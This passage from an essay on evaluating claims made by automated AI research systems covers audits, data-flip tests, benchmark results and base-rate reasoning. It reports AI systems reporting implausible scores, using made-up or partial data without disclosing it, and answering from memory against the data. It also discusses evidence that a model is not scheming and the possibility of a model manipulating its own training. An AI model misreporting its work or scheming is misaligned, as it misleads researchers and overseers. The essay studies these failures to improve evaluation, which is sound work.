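An earlier study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), tested how much an auditor misses by reading only the finished paper. It examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning projects and write them up. The researchers invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have appeared in the systems' training data.

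In one experiment, researchers secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong answer, so even a perfect method should have scored only about 80% or 70%. In 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% three times and 97.48% once. The researchers found no sign that it had trained on the test answers, which could have explained these scores. The system had sometimes used only a small part of the supplied data or made up its own dataset, and some of its papers did not disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither.

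Another experiment tested how the systems choose which result to report. Researchers normally choose between methods using one part of their data and keep the test data for a single final measurement, because the best of many test scores is partly due to luck. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five candidate projects, then reversed the test scores so that the candidates with the worst earlier results had the best test scores. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. The final paper would show only the chosen candidate, so a reader could not tell how it was chosen.

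The team then asked an AI model to detect four kinds of flaw, using 200 projects for each kind. Half of the projects were flawed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Flaw | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts from the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing measures of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
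| Reporting only the best test result | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did no better than chance, flagging 47.0% of flawed projects and 44.3% of sound ones. When it also had the logs and code, it flagged 78.3% of flawed projects and 30.0% of sound ones.

A 30% false-alarm rate is still high. If one project in ten had a particular flaw, the better-informed auditor would flag about 78 flawed projects and 270 sound ones in every 1,000. The researchers also planted some of the flaws and changed the logs to match, so the test provides little evidence about how well the auditor detects flaws that leave no trace in the logs.

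The model in that test dates from 2025, but newer automated auditors also make many errors. In one study reported in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an auditor read scientific code and a description of what it should do, and flagged 61.7% of the defective pieces and 19.8% of the correct ones. Some of the apparent false alarms pointed to real conflicts between the code and its description.

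### An audit in order of cost

Auditors can start with the cheapest checks and stop when a serious problem appears or when the remaining doubt no longer justifies the expense.

1. **Ask for the record.** It should include the code, raw logs, result files, a dated plan and a list of every run, including abandoned ones. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a useful checklist on which authors give the exact command that produces each figure or table. If the claimant will not share the record, the work remains unaudited.

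2. **Compare the runs with the plan.** This can take minutes. The auditor should count from the original plan, since the system's own completion check may have inherited its omissions.

3. **Trace the numbers.** The auditor asks which run produced each important figure, then samples some of the minor ones. In *ReproBridge* (2026), an auditor follows each value back to its output, the record of the run and the script. Timestamps show the order of events, and hashes (digital fingerprints of files) reveal whether a file has changed. A general check that names, settings and figures agree is helpful, but *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) warns that it does not replace an audit of each claim.

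4. **Read the code against the stated method.** This takes someone who knows the field, and it helps to decide beforehand what counts as a mismatch. The instructions in *SciCoQA* (2026) exclude differences in adjustable settings such as the learning rate. The judge of the 135 papers was stricter, objecting for example to a claim of 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

5. **Run the work again.** Recomputing a result from saved data is cheap, while repeating every experiment may cost as much as the original project. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents an automated auditor that reads the code first and then runs it. A different result calls for an explanation from the claimant before any accusation, because a change of hardware can alter the numbers. A matching result confirms that the code produces the reported figure, but if the analysis contains a mistake, the second run will repeat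 it.

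## Testing whether the conclusion follows from the data

Suppose an audit confirms that the AI system in the gene example did compare 40 cell samples and find an average difference of 0.31. The system still may not have based its conclusion on that difference. A model trained on thousands of biology papers might have concluded from them that the gene helps with DNA repair, whatever the samples showed.

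An evaluator can test whether the conclusion follows from the data by changing the data. If the evaluator swaps the labels on the two groups of samples, the difference becomes −0.31, and a system that relies on the data should now reach the opposite conclusion. Reading the original report more closely can't replace this test. Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that two systems can take exactly the same steps on the original data and still respond differently once it changes, so an evaluator can't tell them apart using only the original run.

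### Changing the data and running the analysis again

Zhang and Li tested AI agents on 18 multiple-choice questions from published single-cell studies, which measure how active each gene is in thousands of individual cells. For each question, they chose in advance a simple statistic that shows which answer the data support. They made three altered copies of the data. A null edit shuffles and renames things but leaves the supported answer unchanged, a withdrawal removes the evidence for that answer, and a flip makes the data support a different one. They recomputed the statistic on every copy to confirm that the edit had worked. They also cleaned the files, because one agent had discovered a swap from an old file name left inside a compressed file.

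One question is which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. It is highest for PECAM1, the correct answer. The withdrawal deletes PECAM1 from the data. The flip swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so PAX7 now has the endothelial pattern.

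| Runs | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | Values swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a warning that the data cannot decide | PAX7 |
| 2 (GPT-5.6-Terra) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| 11 (all others) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

All 16 runs were right on the original data, but 11 gave the same answer whatever the data showed. In one of those 11, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types, so an agent could reach the answer by elimination.

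Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy as the share of runs in which the answer is right on the original data, changes or carries a warning after the withdrawal, and follows the flip. On this question the figure is 3 in 16, or 19%, although ordinary accuracy is 100%. The results for all 18 questions show a similar gap.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed the flip | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
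|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (using Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% with the data, 83% without it and 41% on evidence-grounded accuracy. Null edits changed their answers no more often than rerunning the agents did, so chance does not explain the gap. Haiku sometimes changed its answer after a withdrawal without saying that evidence was missing, which makes its lead less impressive. If a run counts only when the agent says that evidence is missing, every agent's score falls to between 17% and 28%.

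The format of the questions caused part of the problem. In only 35% of withdrawal runs, the Claude agents said that the data were not enough to settle the question, and in most of those runs they still gave the original answer because they had to choose one. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the agents chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs and never when the data were intact. Anyone who commissions an analysis from an AI system should therefore let it report that it reached no conclusion.

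### When the data contradict what the model expects

To find out why agents ignored the flips, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while their accuracy with data barely changed. They followed 93% of the flips, up from 58%. Evidently the agents could read the reversed data, but the familiar names had made them less likely to follow it. An evaluator can run the same test on a real claim by hiding the names of genes, drugs or patient groups and repeating the analysis, though this also removes names that a careful analyst would have used.

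Keeping the original answer after a flip can be reasonable. The gene RHO is normally most active in rods, the eye's cells for dim light. After a flip moved its activity to the cones, Claude Sonnet 5 measured about 55 units in cones and 0.8 in rods, decided that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated", and answered rods. Many biologists would have suspected a labelling error too. But in most runs that kept the original answer, the agent mentioned no conflict, and agents followed flips that looked biologically ordinary only slightly more often than other flips.

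The habit also harms research, because a discovery may first appear as data that look wrong. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a crystal pattern with a fivefold symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible. They argue that a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have discarded the observation. Shechtman later won a Nobel Prize for it. An agent that distrusts its data should say so and propose a way to check them, so that a person can decide whether the data or the expectation is wrong.

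The 18 questions all have published answers that a model could remember, and it may have less to recall about a new claim. Zhang and Li also used four synthetic genetics problems, where prior knowledge is little help. On these, the Claude agents' answers changed correctly with the flipped data 53% of the time, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed (47%). For such problems, unstable analysis seems to be a bigger worry than recall, and repeating the analysis several times on the unedited data would expose it.

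An AI judge with an answer key can favor runs that ignore the evidence. When Claude Opus 5.5 graded the runs on flipped data against the original key, a run that followed the evidence had a 12% chance of outscoring one that ignored it. Telling the judge to mark down answers that the agent's own analysis did not support raised this chance to 83%.

### Results that agents collect but do not use

Agents can bypass the data by answering from memory. They may also run a useful experiment and then ignore the result. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains, such as identifying the metals dissolved in a solution. They used an AI model to label the steps in a sample of the runs (forming a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence, changing a belief) and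 to mark how the steps were connected. The Science News article *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* puts the sample at 619 tasks.

Agents ignored some of the evidence they had gathered in 68% of these runs and left a claim untested in 53%. They revised a belief because of contrary evidence in 26%, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7%. One agent retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, never consulted the list, and guessed. Another proposed a molecule whose predicted signal came from six hydrogen atoms when the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the mismatch and submitted the molecule anyway.

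The 68% is not a rate of wrong conclusions. Agents ignored evidence most often (82%) in routine work such as setting up simulations, which they generally did well, and less often (60%) in tasks that required testing hypotheses. Similarly, the 26% is a share of all runs, including any in which the first idea was right and needed no revision. The three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

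In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in somewhat newer models and traced it to the step of identifying the cause. They built 60 simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block genes and observe the effects before naming the fault and proposing a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty to health but named the right fault in only 11. This was possible because changing a gene further down the chain can compensate for a fault without correcting it. A successful treatment was therefore weak evidence that the agent had understood the cause.

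The agents usually had useful evidence. For organisms where experiments could separate the true fault from a rival, 91% of sessions included at least one such experiment, but the agents named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. In one session, three experiments in a row counted against a gene called G008, but the agent ran 14 more and then named it as the fault.

Gogleva and colleagues next gave the models complete records of past sessions. When the records also listed two possible causes and the result each one predicted for every experiment, the models picked the right cause 88% to 100% of the time. Without the predictions, they picked it 51% to 74% of the time. They could find the decisive result and interpret it, but had trouble working out what each cause predicted. An evaluator can help by asking for those predictions in writing before anyone looks at the results.

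Agents that both raised and lowered the true cause named it correctly in 71% of sessions, compared with 4% when they tested it in only one direction. Part of this gap may arise because agents that already suspected the right cause tested it more thoroughly. Still, it is reasonable to ask anyone claiming a discovery to test both directions. For example, if removing a gene slows DNA repair, putting it back should restore the repair.

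### Right answers with the wrong explanation

A claimant may get the right result from the data, then draw a general rule that the same data contradict. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) calls this "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism". Agents worked with a simulated light detector buried in ice and looked for a way to tell muons from electrons by the arrival times of the light each particle produces. One sound method is to measure what share of the light arrives within a nanosecond of the first photon. Several agents instead used the spread of the arrival times.

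According to Gemini 2.5 Flash, electrons set off a shower of other particles, so their light should always be more spread out. The model's own results supported this prediction at only one of three distances.

| Distance from detector | Spread for muons | Spread for electrons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 4.73 ns | 5.68 ns |
| 20 m | 10.25 ns | 9.10 ns |
| 25 m | 8.84 ns | 6.61 ns |

Even the result at 10 metres was uncertain, because the sign of the difference varied among 25 runs of the same size. Eulig attributes the reversal to a change in what drives the spread. Muons produce a thin tail of late photons, which dominates the measurement when little light reaches the detector. A rule based only on the 10-metre result would describe conditions that no longer hold at 20 metres. Many rules can fit the tested range and disagree outside it, so a correct answer within that range does not show which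 rule to use beyond it.

Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake, which shows that an agent can correct one false belief without checking its others. Its instructions included the false claim that electrons produce more early light, which it rejected based on the evidence. It then chose the spread as its method, claiming that geometry alone gives muons a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its own figures at 10 metres were 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons.

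Eulig found this pattern in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini models. He classified the runs himself and used only one simulation, so the counts show that the failure happens but are weak evidence of how common it is.

Eulig proposes using the explanation to predict what will happen under conditions that the claimant did not use to support it. Gemini's rule predicts that electrons will have the larger spread at 20 metres, but the table shows that they don't. This check caught four of the seven cases. Catching the other three required comparing the agent's method with one already known to work, which evaluators of a new discovery may not have. Eulig also designed both checks after identifying the cases, so the checks may do worse on new ones. A claim that passes still isn't proved, because a wrong explanation can happen to predict correctly in every condition tested.

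### Scoring the strength of the evidence

When nobody knows the right answer, evaluators can still score how well an AI supports its claims. *TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 40 tasks based on published studies in ten fields. An agent receives the data and a neutral research goal, but not the study's findings or methods. The agent decides what to claim, and an AI judge scores each claim on 29 items grouped under six properties.

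Four agents running on the same model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, with no reliable difference between them. Their scores on the individual properties are more informative.

| Property | Points available | Share earned by the four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that others can trace and check | 45 | 78–81% |
| Novelty | 10 | 83–87% |
| Conditions that would refute the claim | 5 | 29–33% |
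| Controls and rival explanations | 15 | 11–16% |
| Robustness | 15 | 9–14% |
| Testing on other datasets | 10 | 0–0.4% |

A claim could earn 55 points for traceable evidence and novelty without passing any test designed to disprove it. The overall score is even more generous. It is 0.6 times the score of the agent's best claim plus 0.2 times that of its second best, plus up to 20 bonus points for making several adequate claims and for matching the original study. Points are deducted for claims that the agent's own results contradict. The agents earned about 44 of the 80 points available for their best two claims, and most of the rest of their overall score came from the bonuses.

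The near-zero marks for other datasets arose partly because some tasks supplied only one block of data. However, Yang and colleagues note that agents rarely set aside part of the data for a later test even when they could have. The high marks for novelty also call for some caution, because a remembered finding could pass as new. The source studies date from 2018 to 2024, so the model may have seen them in training, and the judge compares each claim only with work published before its source study.

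Such a score can show whether an agent ran the tests that a claim needs, and whether the results agree with what it wrote. But a true claim scores badly if the agent tested it little, and a high score does not prove a claim true, just as meeting the scientists' conditions would not have proved any of the 135 papers right. A score of 60 also does not mean a 60% chance of being right, since the weights are choices and nobody has compared the scores with how such claims later fared. The benchmark's creators had not yet checked the AI judge against human experts. The profile may not fit the strongest models, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a mid-level model and ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

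### Five checks to ask for

The weakest properties in the table make a good list of requests. In the gene example, suppose the claim is that cells without the gene repair their DNA more slowly.

| Check | What to ask for | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Shuffle the labels that say which samples lack the gene, and repeat the analysis. It should find nothing | The method reports an effect in any data |
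| Robustness test | Repeat the analysis with other reasonable methods and exclusions | The result depends on one arbitrary choice or a few odd samples |
| Independent dataset | Fix the analysis, then apply it to cells from another laboratory | The result is a quirk of the first dataset |
| Rival explanation | Compare cells that divide at the same rate, in case slow division accounts for the slow repair | That particular rival, though not one that nobody has considered |
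| Condition of refutation | State beforehand which result would sink the claim, such as no recovery when the gene is put back | The claimant can reinterpret any result as support |

A control can change the method of analysis instead of shuffling the data. In one *TruthInsightBench* task, a chemical response curve has sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect but could come from the mathematical method used to fill the gaps between measurements. Trying a different method would test this. Running a system on many shuffled datasets can also show how often it reports discoveries that are not there.

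Robustness tests are most useful when the claimant reports all of them. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey. One agent had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both succeeded using defensible methods. For each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood, the first reported a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower), while the second found essentially no change.

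The two results conflict less than they appear to. In the same units, the second agent's interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to rule out an effect that small. A reader who saw only the two verdicts would miss this, so evaluators should ask for the estimate and interval from every analysis the claimant tried.

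Fa and Culjak argue that AI has removed the old excuse for skipping such work, because an agent that can produce a polished analysis with almost no effort can look for flaws in it just as easily. They want journals to expect both. But reanalysing one survey cannot establish that vitamin D affects mood, however many versions of the analysis agree, because people with more vitamin D may also differ in ways that the survey did not record. Settling the question would take an experiment, such as a trial that gives vitamin D to some people at random.

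## Estimating how likely a rare claim is to be true

Suppose a claim has passed every test described so far, so the runs took place, the numbers match the logs, and the conclusion changes when the data change. The probability that the claim is true still depends on how rare true claims of its kind are and how often false ones pass the same tests.

### What one check can establish

If an AI system makes 1,000 claims of one kind and 20 of them are true, the base rate is 2%. A check, such as a statistical test or an expert review, might pass 90% of the true claims (its true-pass rate) and 10% of the false ones (its false-pass rate). It would then pass 18 of the 20 true claims and 98 of the 980 false ones, so 18 of the 116 passing claims, or about 15.5%, would be true. A claim that passed would be almost eight times as likely to be true as it was before the check, but about five in six passing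 claims would still be false.

If b is the base rate, t the true-pass rate and f the false-pass rate, the general formula is:

P(true, given that it passed) = b × t ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of claims that are true and pass, and the denominator is the share of all claims that pass. In the example, this gives 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098), or about 0.155.

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the check, there is 1 true claim for every 49 false ones. Passing multiplies these odds by t ÷ f, which is 9 here, so the claims that pass include 9 true ones for every 49 false ones. Statisticians call t ÷ f the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strongly a pass supports a claim.

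*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) points out that the likelihood ratio, which is the true-pass rate divided by the false-pass rate, depends largely on the false-pass rate. The true-pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so once a check passes most true claims, it can improve much further only by passing fewer false ones. The paper's example is AI systems that reconstruct what a person is seeing from their brain activity. If judges ask whether the picture looks realistic, they might pass 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones, because the image generator makes everything look realistic. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06. If judges must instead use the picture to identify the right image among 100, they might pass 90% of genuine reconstructions and 1% of spurious ones, a ratio of 90. With a base rate of 2%, passing the first test raises the probability that a reconstruction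 is genuine to only about 2.1%, while passing the second raises it to about 65%. Judging a report by its fluency has the same problem as judging a picture by its realism, and training an AI to win approval can make the problem worse.

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis made this reasoning famous by applying it to published research in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). There, the check is a test of statistical significance, which usually passes 5% of false claims. In one example, a study tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten of the links are real. If the study can detect 60% of real links, it will find about 6 of them along with 5,000 false ones, so each reported link has only about a 0.12% chance of being real. If bias also leads researchers to report a tenth of their negative results as positive, the chance falls to 0.044%.

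AI systems can produce a similar bias by analyzing the same claim repeatedly. Suppose a system runs ten independent analyses of each claim and reports every claim that passes at least once. A false claim has a 65% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and nearly every true claim passes too. In the running example, only about 3% of the reported claims would be true. An evaluator who sees one successful analysis therefore needs to know how many the system ran.

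Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false findings are more common than many people suspect, but objected that Ioannidis's model greatly understates how much evidence a study can provide. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any significance threshold, and that in his own examples the probability that a finding is true ranged from 0.1% to 85%, depending on the kind of study. The exchange suggests that a claim that passes a test by a wide margin deserves more credit than one that barely passes, so the evaluator should ask how often a false claim would produce a result as strong as this one.

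### When two checks make the same mistakes

Now suppose the claims go through a second check with the same rates, 90% and 10%. This check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

| How the second check relates to the first | True claims passing both | False claims passing both | Chance that a claim passing both is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its errors are independent | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% |
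| Half of the false claims that passed the first check are certain to pass the second | 16.2 | 53.9 | 23% |
| It passes exactly the same claims | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |

In the middle row, 49 of the 98 false claims are certain to pass again, and a tenth of the other 49 also pass. The second check can have the same error rates in all three rows, so testing it by itself would not show which row applies. An evaluator would have to run both checks on the same claims, with known answers, and see whether they err on the same ones.

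The first row shows why independent replication is valuable, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) argued in a response to Ioannidis. The other two rows show how easily the benefit can disappear. For example, a second AI model reviewing the same report may miss most of the errors the first reviewer missed, while another laboratory using a different method is less likely to.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this problem could make an assessment of AI safety badly overconfident even if every study behind it is sound. They imagine ten papers, each providing evidence that a new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the papers are independent, their combined evidence makes scheming very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. Even if the uncertainty reported in each paper were correct, the assessment would be wrong if whoever combined the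 papers treated the shared doubt about that theory as ten independent doubts.

Suppose each of the ten papers has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is scheming. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that their shared theory is wrong, and all ten would clear a scheming model in that case, the chance is at least 5%. The papers together can then multiply the odds that the model is safe by at most 20, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would not raise that limit.

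Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to three causes. AI researchers built from the same model share its training and its errors, human reviewers share biases, and whole fields share methods and assumptions. Some correlations are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. Others can involve a group of papers in which no two appear related. Correlations can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

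*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a similar effect across a whole field. Each study's estimate is the true effect plus the study's own random error and a bias it shares with other studies using AI. Adding more studies averages out the random errors but doesn't remove the shared bias. The simulation uses assumed values, so it shows that this can happen but not how large the effect is in practice.

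Bowkis and colleagues suggest using a Bayesian belief network, a tool from safety engineering that maps how conclusions depend on shared assumptions and calculates the combined probability. The network can account for the dependencies that someone has noticed. Another option is to rely on a few key papers, which simplifies the dependencies but requires trusting whoever chose the papers.

### Base rates from problems with hidden answers

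The formula's estimate is only as accurate as the base rate that goes into it. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objected to Ioannidis's argument on the grounds that nobody can know in advance what share of hypotheses is true. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that other critics found his assumed shares too pessimistic. Evaluators can at least measure the base rate, rather than guess it, by giving an AI system problems whose answers they have and it does not.

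Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *UNSATZ*, tested AI agents on 80 simulated systems, one of which was an ecosystem with two visible populations and two hidden food supplies. A program generated the equations from secret starting values, so no agent could have read about them. Each agent ran a limited set of experiments and proposed equations to explain the results, while separate software fitted the constants. The researchers then tested the agent's final model under conditions the agent had not seen, including more extreme starting points, new interventions and much longer runs. For most systems, a model passed if its average error on the hardest group of tests was less than a tenth of the system's variation.

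GPT-6-Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems (60%) and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38 (48%). The other seven agents solved between 17 and 24. The top two agents submitted a complete model almost every time, so their scores are close to the share of their final claims that were right.

But these scores only measure correct predictions, so a model can pass with a wrong explanation. Of the 230 final models that passed, 25 had the wrong number of hidden quantities. In the ecosystem, GPT-6-Astra's passing model had populations using up the wrong food supplies. A base rate for claims about mechanisms should therefore be lower than 60%.

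*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used published findings instead of simulations. It gave agents the research questions from 30 papers on how language models behave, but not the papers' experiments or conclusions. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or end. The agents designed and ran their own experiments. An AI model then split their conclusions into separate claims and compared them with the paper's.

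On average, between 37% and 52% of an agent's claims matched the published findings. An unmatched claim could still be true, since an agent might find something the original researchers missed, but the researchers judged only 5% to 11% of the unmatched claims to be plausible alternatives. Most of the rest contradicted the paper or were irrelevant to the question. The agents date from August 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. Scores also varied greatly between tasks and even between repeated runs of the same task, which suggests that a single average can be misleading.

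A third benchmark, TruthHypo, makes it possible to estimate a false-pass rate. In *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave models 2,024 pairs, such as a chemical and a gene, and asked whether the two were related and how. The real relations came from papers published after the models' training data ended. The researchers added unrelated pairs, which made up a third of the total. The best model, GPT-4o with access to earlier literature and a database of known relations, gave the right answer for 67% of the pairs.

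When GPT-4o asserted that some relation existed, it was right 87% of the time, but two thirds of the pairs were in fact related. The published figures imply that it detected about 1,203 of the 1,350 real relations (a true-pass rate of 89%) and wrongly asserted a relation for about 186 of the 674 unrelated pairs (a false-pass rate of 28%). If only 2% of the pairs had been related, as in the running example, it would have passed about 18 true claims and 270 false ones per 1,000 pairs, and only 6% of its assertions would have been right. Some of the "unrelated" pairs may have real relations that nobody has recorded, so the actual false-pass rate could be lower. Even so, accuracy on a benchmark with many true claims is a poor guide to accuracy in a search where true claims are rare.

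### Base rates from claims that people later tested

The other main way to estimate how likely a claim is to be true is to look at how often similar claims have held up when tested. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six (3.6%) were replicated consistently. Some of the others may still be real, because a small study can miss a weak effect. Links that attract three studies may also not be typical.

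Comparable records for AI systems are still short. *When AI Does Science (2025)* followed up three radiation biology hypotheses from the AI system Kosmos, and two failed. With three cases, the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 91%. A longer record helps only if it includes the failures. Evaluators should also note which tests the earlier claims had already passed. The 166 gene links had all had a positive result in at least one study, so applying the formula to that first study would count the same evidence twice.

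Without any record, evaluators can ask experts for a probability, but this is a weak substitute. Bao and colleagues asked 6,749 scientists to rate hypotheses that AI had generated from the scientists' own papers. The scientists gave higher probabilities to hypotheses that resembled their own ideas. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so we can't tell whether this preference was justified.

### From solvable problems to open ones

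Every problem in a benchmark with hidden answers has an answer, and the designers usually make sure that a solver can reach it. Ji and colleagues kept a simulated system only if its true equations, fitted to experiments within the agent's budget, could pass the final tests. Wang and colleagues chose papers with clear findings that an agent could reproduce within 24 hours using public data. Xiong and colleagues kept only relations that several papers had reported. But for an open problem, the available data may not contain the answer, or the answer may require an idea that nobody has had.

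Mathematics offers a rough comparison, because people have given AI systems both solved and unsolved problems.

| Problems | Status when the AI systems tried them | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof, second round | Solved, but with no published proof | Human referees gave at least one passing grade on 7 of 10 |
| OpenFrontiers | Solved during 2026, with no internet access for the agents | The best agent solved 7 of 40 |
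| FrontierMath Erdős | Open | The best agent solved 2 of 68 |

The last row comes from *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which also describes First Proof. It tested five AI models on 68 of the many conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, with a budget of up to $300 for each conjecture. GPT-6-Astra settled two, and the other models settled none. In *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026), agents with internet access solved up to 27 of the 40 problems that already had published solutions, but nearly always after downloading the solution. No agent solved an open problem without finding a solution online.

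The fall from 70% to 3% reflects more than the difference between solved and open problems. Thomas Bloom picked the Erdős problems that seemed hardest and most interesting. First Proof accepted proofs in ordinary prose, while the other two required proofs in Lean, and an AI may find a correct argument that it cannot formalise. First Proof's result also combines four systems. All these rates are per problem attempted, so they would understate the reliability of a system that makes a claim only when it has found something. They also go out of date quickly as new models appear.

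### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of earlier cases that supplies the base rate. A claim that is the first of its kind belongs to several reference classes, and their base rates may differ widely. For example, when an AI company announces that its model has solved another Erdős problem, an outsider might want to know how often such attempts succeed.

*From Solvers to Research (2026)* describes how an AI system and human experts went through 700 Erdős conjectures labelled open and dealt with 13. Eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature, and nobody had checked that all the others were really open, so 13 in 700 is not a success rate. Only five seemed to be new solutions by the AI. Adamczewski and Bloom report that another system settled nine of 353 formal statements, but these included variants and parts of problems, and it clearly resolved only four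 whole problems. On their own benchmark, the count was two in 68. The three counts involve different systems, budgets and levels of difficulty. Bloom had earlier criticised using the full list as a benchmark, partly because its problems vary so much in difficulty, and many that AI solved were obscure and yielded to well-known techniques.

Company announcements cannot supply the missing rate because "successes are announced and failures are not," as the mathematician Terence Tao said in a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote.

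Judging a new claim by only the most similar past cases can change the estimate a lot. Excluding simulated networks, the nine agents tested by Ji and colleagues solved 71% of the predictable systems that changed over time and had no hidden quantities, but only 12% of those with two or more hidden quantities. The overall average would be far off for both groups. But each extra condition leaves fewer cases to compare, and a truly new claim has no exact precedent, so no neutral rule can determine when to stop narrowing the group.

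There are three possible base rates for the claim that the gene helps cells repair their DNA. The first is the 3.6% of gene–disease links that were replicated consistently. *The Certainty Bound (2026)* gives the second, nearly five false positives for every true one, or about 17% true, for studies of candidate genes, which researchers choose in advance because they seem likely to matter. The third is the 58% of Kosmos's interpretations that experts supported. None of these fits well, because the first two concern human studies of disease, and the third comes from 19 statements that experts judged without doing new laboratory experiments.

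Now suppose that the claim passes a new check that passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones.

| Starting base rate | After one check | After a second, independent check |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 25% | 75% |
| 17% | 65% | 94% |
| 58% | 93% | 99% |

After one check, the claim therefore has between a 25% and a 93% chance of being true, depending on which earlier claims it most resembles. A single figure from the middle would hide the disagreement about which claims those are. After a second independent check, the claim is more likely true than false from all three starting points, so people who disagree about the reference class can still agree that the next experiment is worth running.

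Someone who cannot defend any particular base rate can still calculate how high it must be for a claim that passes a check to be more likely true than false. It must be above f ÷ (t + f), which is 10% for this check and about 1.2% for a claim that passes two independent checks of the same quality. Judging whether more than one in ten such claims is true is often easier than estimating exactly how many are.

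## Limiting false discoveries when a system makes many claims

An AI system can test more ideas in a night than a laboratory tests in a year, and any check will let some false ones through. Sargsyan (2025) points out in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* that a system testing 2,000 hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold will report about 100 discoveries even if every hypothesis is false. Statistical methods can keep the false discovery rate of such a batch below a chosen level, but they all depend on knowing what the data would look like if a claim were false.

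### From p-values to a list of accepted claims

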